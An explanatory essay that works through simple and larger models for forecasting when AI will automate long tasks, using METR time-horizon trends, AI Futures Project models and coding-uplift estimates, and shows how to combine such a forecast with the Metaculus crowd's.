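The doubling of task lengths makes a good first model because anyone can redo the arithmetic. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measurement. METR gives each AI more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, usually by paying professionals to attempt it. It then fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the time a skilled person would need. The AI's *time horizon* is the task length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%.

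The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

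A model's time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) points out that GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. Its 50% horizon was 5.5 times as long, a gap of about two and a half doublings.

If the horizon doubles every D months, then after t months it is the current horizon times 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to a target and solving for t gives

date = start + D × log₂(target / current).

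In April 2026 the best 80% horizon was about three hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 55.7 times as long, or 5.8 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the horizon reaches a working month in about 23 months, in March 2028. At seven months per doubling, METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025, it takes about 41 months, until September 2029.

METR has since published newer measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). They show that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about one working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

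METR's headline figures are usually 50% horizons, so they have to be converted for a model built on 80% success. If the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is still 5.5, as it was for GPT-5, 40 hours at 50% corresponds to about 7.3 hours at 80%. The ratio may be larger. Readers of the post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 50% and 80% trends, which used to move together, had begun to diverge, and some suspected that measurement noise had inflated the latest 50% figures.

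Even a rough estimate of 7.3 hours is informative, because it is close to the eight hours that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel didn't expect AI to reach until 2028 or 2030. If the conversion is about right, AI will pass eight hours within weeks.

The table starts from 7.3 hours in November 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues have used the targets of one and three working years and the doubling time of 5.5 months as inputs.

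| Target, at 80% success | Doublings needed | D = 3.6 months | D = 5.5 months | D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 4.5 | March 2028 | December 2028 | July 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 8.1 | April 2029 | August 2030 | August 2031 |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 9.7 | October 2029 | April 2031 | July 2032 |

### Which inputs matter

Errors in the current horizon matter least, because doubling or halving it moves the date by only one doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at D = 3.6. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%,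 which would delay the date by little more than a month.

The past doubling time is also fairly secure, since it moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. However, people with more skill may have attempted the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more data. The future doubling time is much less certain, and changing it from 3.6 to 7 months delays the one-year target by 28 months. In December 2025 Kokotajlo suspected that the fast pace since 2024 came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. He expected companies to run short of the computing power needed to keep expanding it at that rate. Eleven months later the pace hadn't slowed, but a shortage of computing power could still slow it.

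Someone has to guess how long a task AI must be able to do before it can replace a programmer, a researcher or an office worker, because this can't be measured. If the length of task AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, choosing three years instead of one month makes the forecast date 19 months later.

Very different inputs can also give nearly the same date. A one-month target with seven-month doublings gives July 2029, and a three-year target with 3.6-month doublings gives October 2029. Measuring the 80% horizon in November 2027 would show which pace is closer to the truth, because the horizon should be about 24 hours if doublings take seven months and about 74 hours if they take 3.6.

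### What the small model leaves out

The model assumes a longer horizon means AI can do more of the work that matters. METR warns against reading too much into the horizon. Its human testers had little background on each task, so METR compares an eight-hour task to a day's work by a new hire or freelancer, not by someone who knows the project. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. AI agents did worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

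The November update included tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and maths, so progress there may not carry over to choosing a research direction. If AI has to do both, a date extrapolated from checkable tasks is too early.

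Doublings may not be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises more steadily with each doubling, so recent growth is a better guide than growth below 30 minutes. But Fithian could not check whether this pattern holds for year-long tasks, which are far longer than those in the data.

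Measuring those tasks will be difficult. In May METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already announced work on raising that ceiling, and the November update added longer tasks. Kokotajlo worried that METR would largely give up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost more to build and to pay people to complete. The best test of the model could then be unavailable when the forecasts for different doubling times start to diverge.

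### The AI Futures Project's larger model

The AI Futures Project began with the same extrapolation and added some factors it leaves out, including limits on chips and staff and the help that AI gives to research. Its December 2025 model also allows each doubling to be easier than the one before, because some future AI will presumably outperform people at tasks of every length. Such an AI would have no finite horizon, so the curve would eventually have to rise faster than any exponential. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model predicted the full automation of coding in 2029. Using a plain exponential instead moved the date to 2034, or to 2030 with four-month doublings.

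The larger model also goes beyond coding to estimate how quickly AI will acquire "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, and how much faster AI will improve once it can do all AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the next step, from superhuman AI researchers to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. People with long timelines often expect a shortage of data from outside AI research to delay that step. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research, such as METR's report on Anthropic, doesn't show whether they are right.

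In 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the group's earlier model, which accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario. It mainly targeted a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / (1 − 0.9), or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, wherever it starts. On this curve, an AI with a 15-minute horizon reaches one working month after about 28 months, and an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon, 60 billion times shorter, gets there after about 45.

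The critic also drew two curves that fitted METR's past data about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. With only 11 data points and at least nine adjustable inputs in the full model, the choice between such curves depended on the authors' assumptions. The critic thought the extra detail had made the model look more rigorous without making it more reliable.

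Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several of the errors and paid the critic $500 for finding them. They maintained that AI able to replace the best programmers by 2027 was a serious possibility, and challenged others to build a better model. The critic declined to offer an alternative and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. But choosing such a plan still requires some idea of the range of possible dates, because few plans work equally well for 2027 and 2060.

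In December 2025, the group's replacement model gave dates three to five years later, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence. This supports the critic's view that the earlier model's dates came from its structure. But less than a year later, Lifland and colleagues were again forecasting that AI would probably overtake human AI researchers in 2027. If that happens, the flawed model will have been closer than its replacement. Finding errors in a model is a good reason to trust its date less, but it doesn't show that the date is too early.

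In the summer of 2026 the group stopped relying on time horizons alone, partly because nobody knew which horizon would be enough to automate coding. It now gives most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. A simple version assumes that the uplift minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help, grows exponentially:

date = start + D × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)).

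Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months for the part of the uplift above 1. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which requires log₂(19/1), or 4.2, doublings and takes about 21 months. A METR study had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would lengthen the estimate to 33 months.

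Even Kokotajlo borrowed one of these inputs. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of two to four months, but he chose five months, partly because two researchers he respects thought growth was slower. He was also reassured that he got similar dates from horizons, uplift and revenue. But he had guessed the inputs for all three, and the group admitted that it might have subconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed its views.

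Most newcomers will learn more from a model they can work out by hand than from a larger one. They can then use the larger model to see which of the simple model's omissions matter. They should leave plenty of room for error in both.

### Combining a model with the crowd's forecast

On 6 December 2026 the Metaculus crowd gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 15 April 2030. Suppose a newcomer treats the nine dates in the table as equally likely. Five of them come before the crowd's date, which gives a 56% chance. If the newcomer also thinks there is a 10% chance that the trend stalls before general AI arrives, the figure falls to 50%.

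The model and the crowd forecast different events, so the model doesn't confirm the crowd's forecast, even though both forecasts and their average are 50%. The model is about AI that completes very long software tasks. The Metaculus question requires a system that can also assemble a model car and pass as human for two hours.

Before averaging, the newcomer has to turn the model's output into a forecast for the Metaculus question. They might give the question's criteria a 40% chance of being met by the deadline if AI reaches the software target in time, and 10% if it doesn't. Their own forecast is then 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%, or 25%, half the crowd's. Averaging the two forecasts through their odds, the method Epoch AI used in its review, gives about 37%. If the newcomer had ignored the definitions and used the model's 50% directly, it would have matched the crowd's forecast, hiding a large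 disagreement and making the average 13 percentage points higher.

Equal weights cause another problem if both forecasts use the same evidence. The newcomer's model uses only METR's trend, which many Metaculus forecasters have probably seen too, directly or through the AI Futures Project. Suppose the crowd's forecast is an equal mix of the trend, which points to 25%, and other evidence, which points to 75%. (Odds of 1 to 3 and 3 to 1 combine to even odds, or 50%.) Averaging the crowd's 50% with the newcomer's 25% then gives the trend three-quarters of the total weight, with one-half coming from the newcomer's model and one-quarter from the crowd's forecast. If the trend and the other evidence deserve equal weight, the newcomer should stay at the crowd's 50%.

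The same problem appears in the formula for the most accurate mix of two dates. If the newcomer's typical error is a, the crowd's is b and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the newcomer's date should get a weight of

(b² − ρab) / (a² + b² − 2ρab).

If the newcomer's forecast is typically off by ten years and the crowd's by five, the newcomer's gets 20% of the weight when their errors are unrelated, about 11% when the correlation is 0.3, and none when it is 0.5. Nobody knows the real values, but a less accurate forecast may well add nothing when it draws on the same sources. To contribute something, a newcomer needs information the crowd has missed or underused, such as a specialist's knowledge of robotics.

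Even if someone's model deserves no weight in the average, they can still use it to work out what to watch for and how a chip shortage would change the date. Nanda uses his own views in much this way, working hard to form them but mostly deferring when he makes big decisions. The newcomer in this example could report 25% as their own forecast and 50% as the one they act on, and name Metaculus as the reason for the difference.
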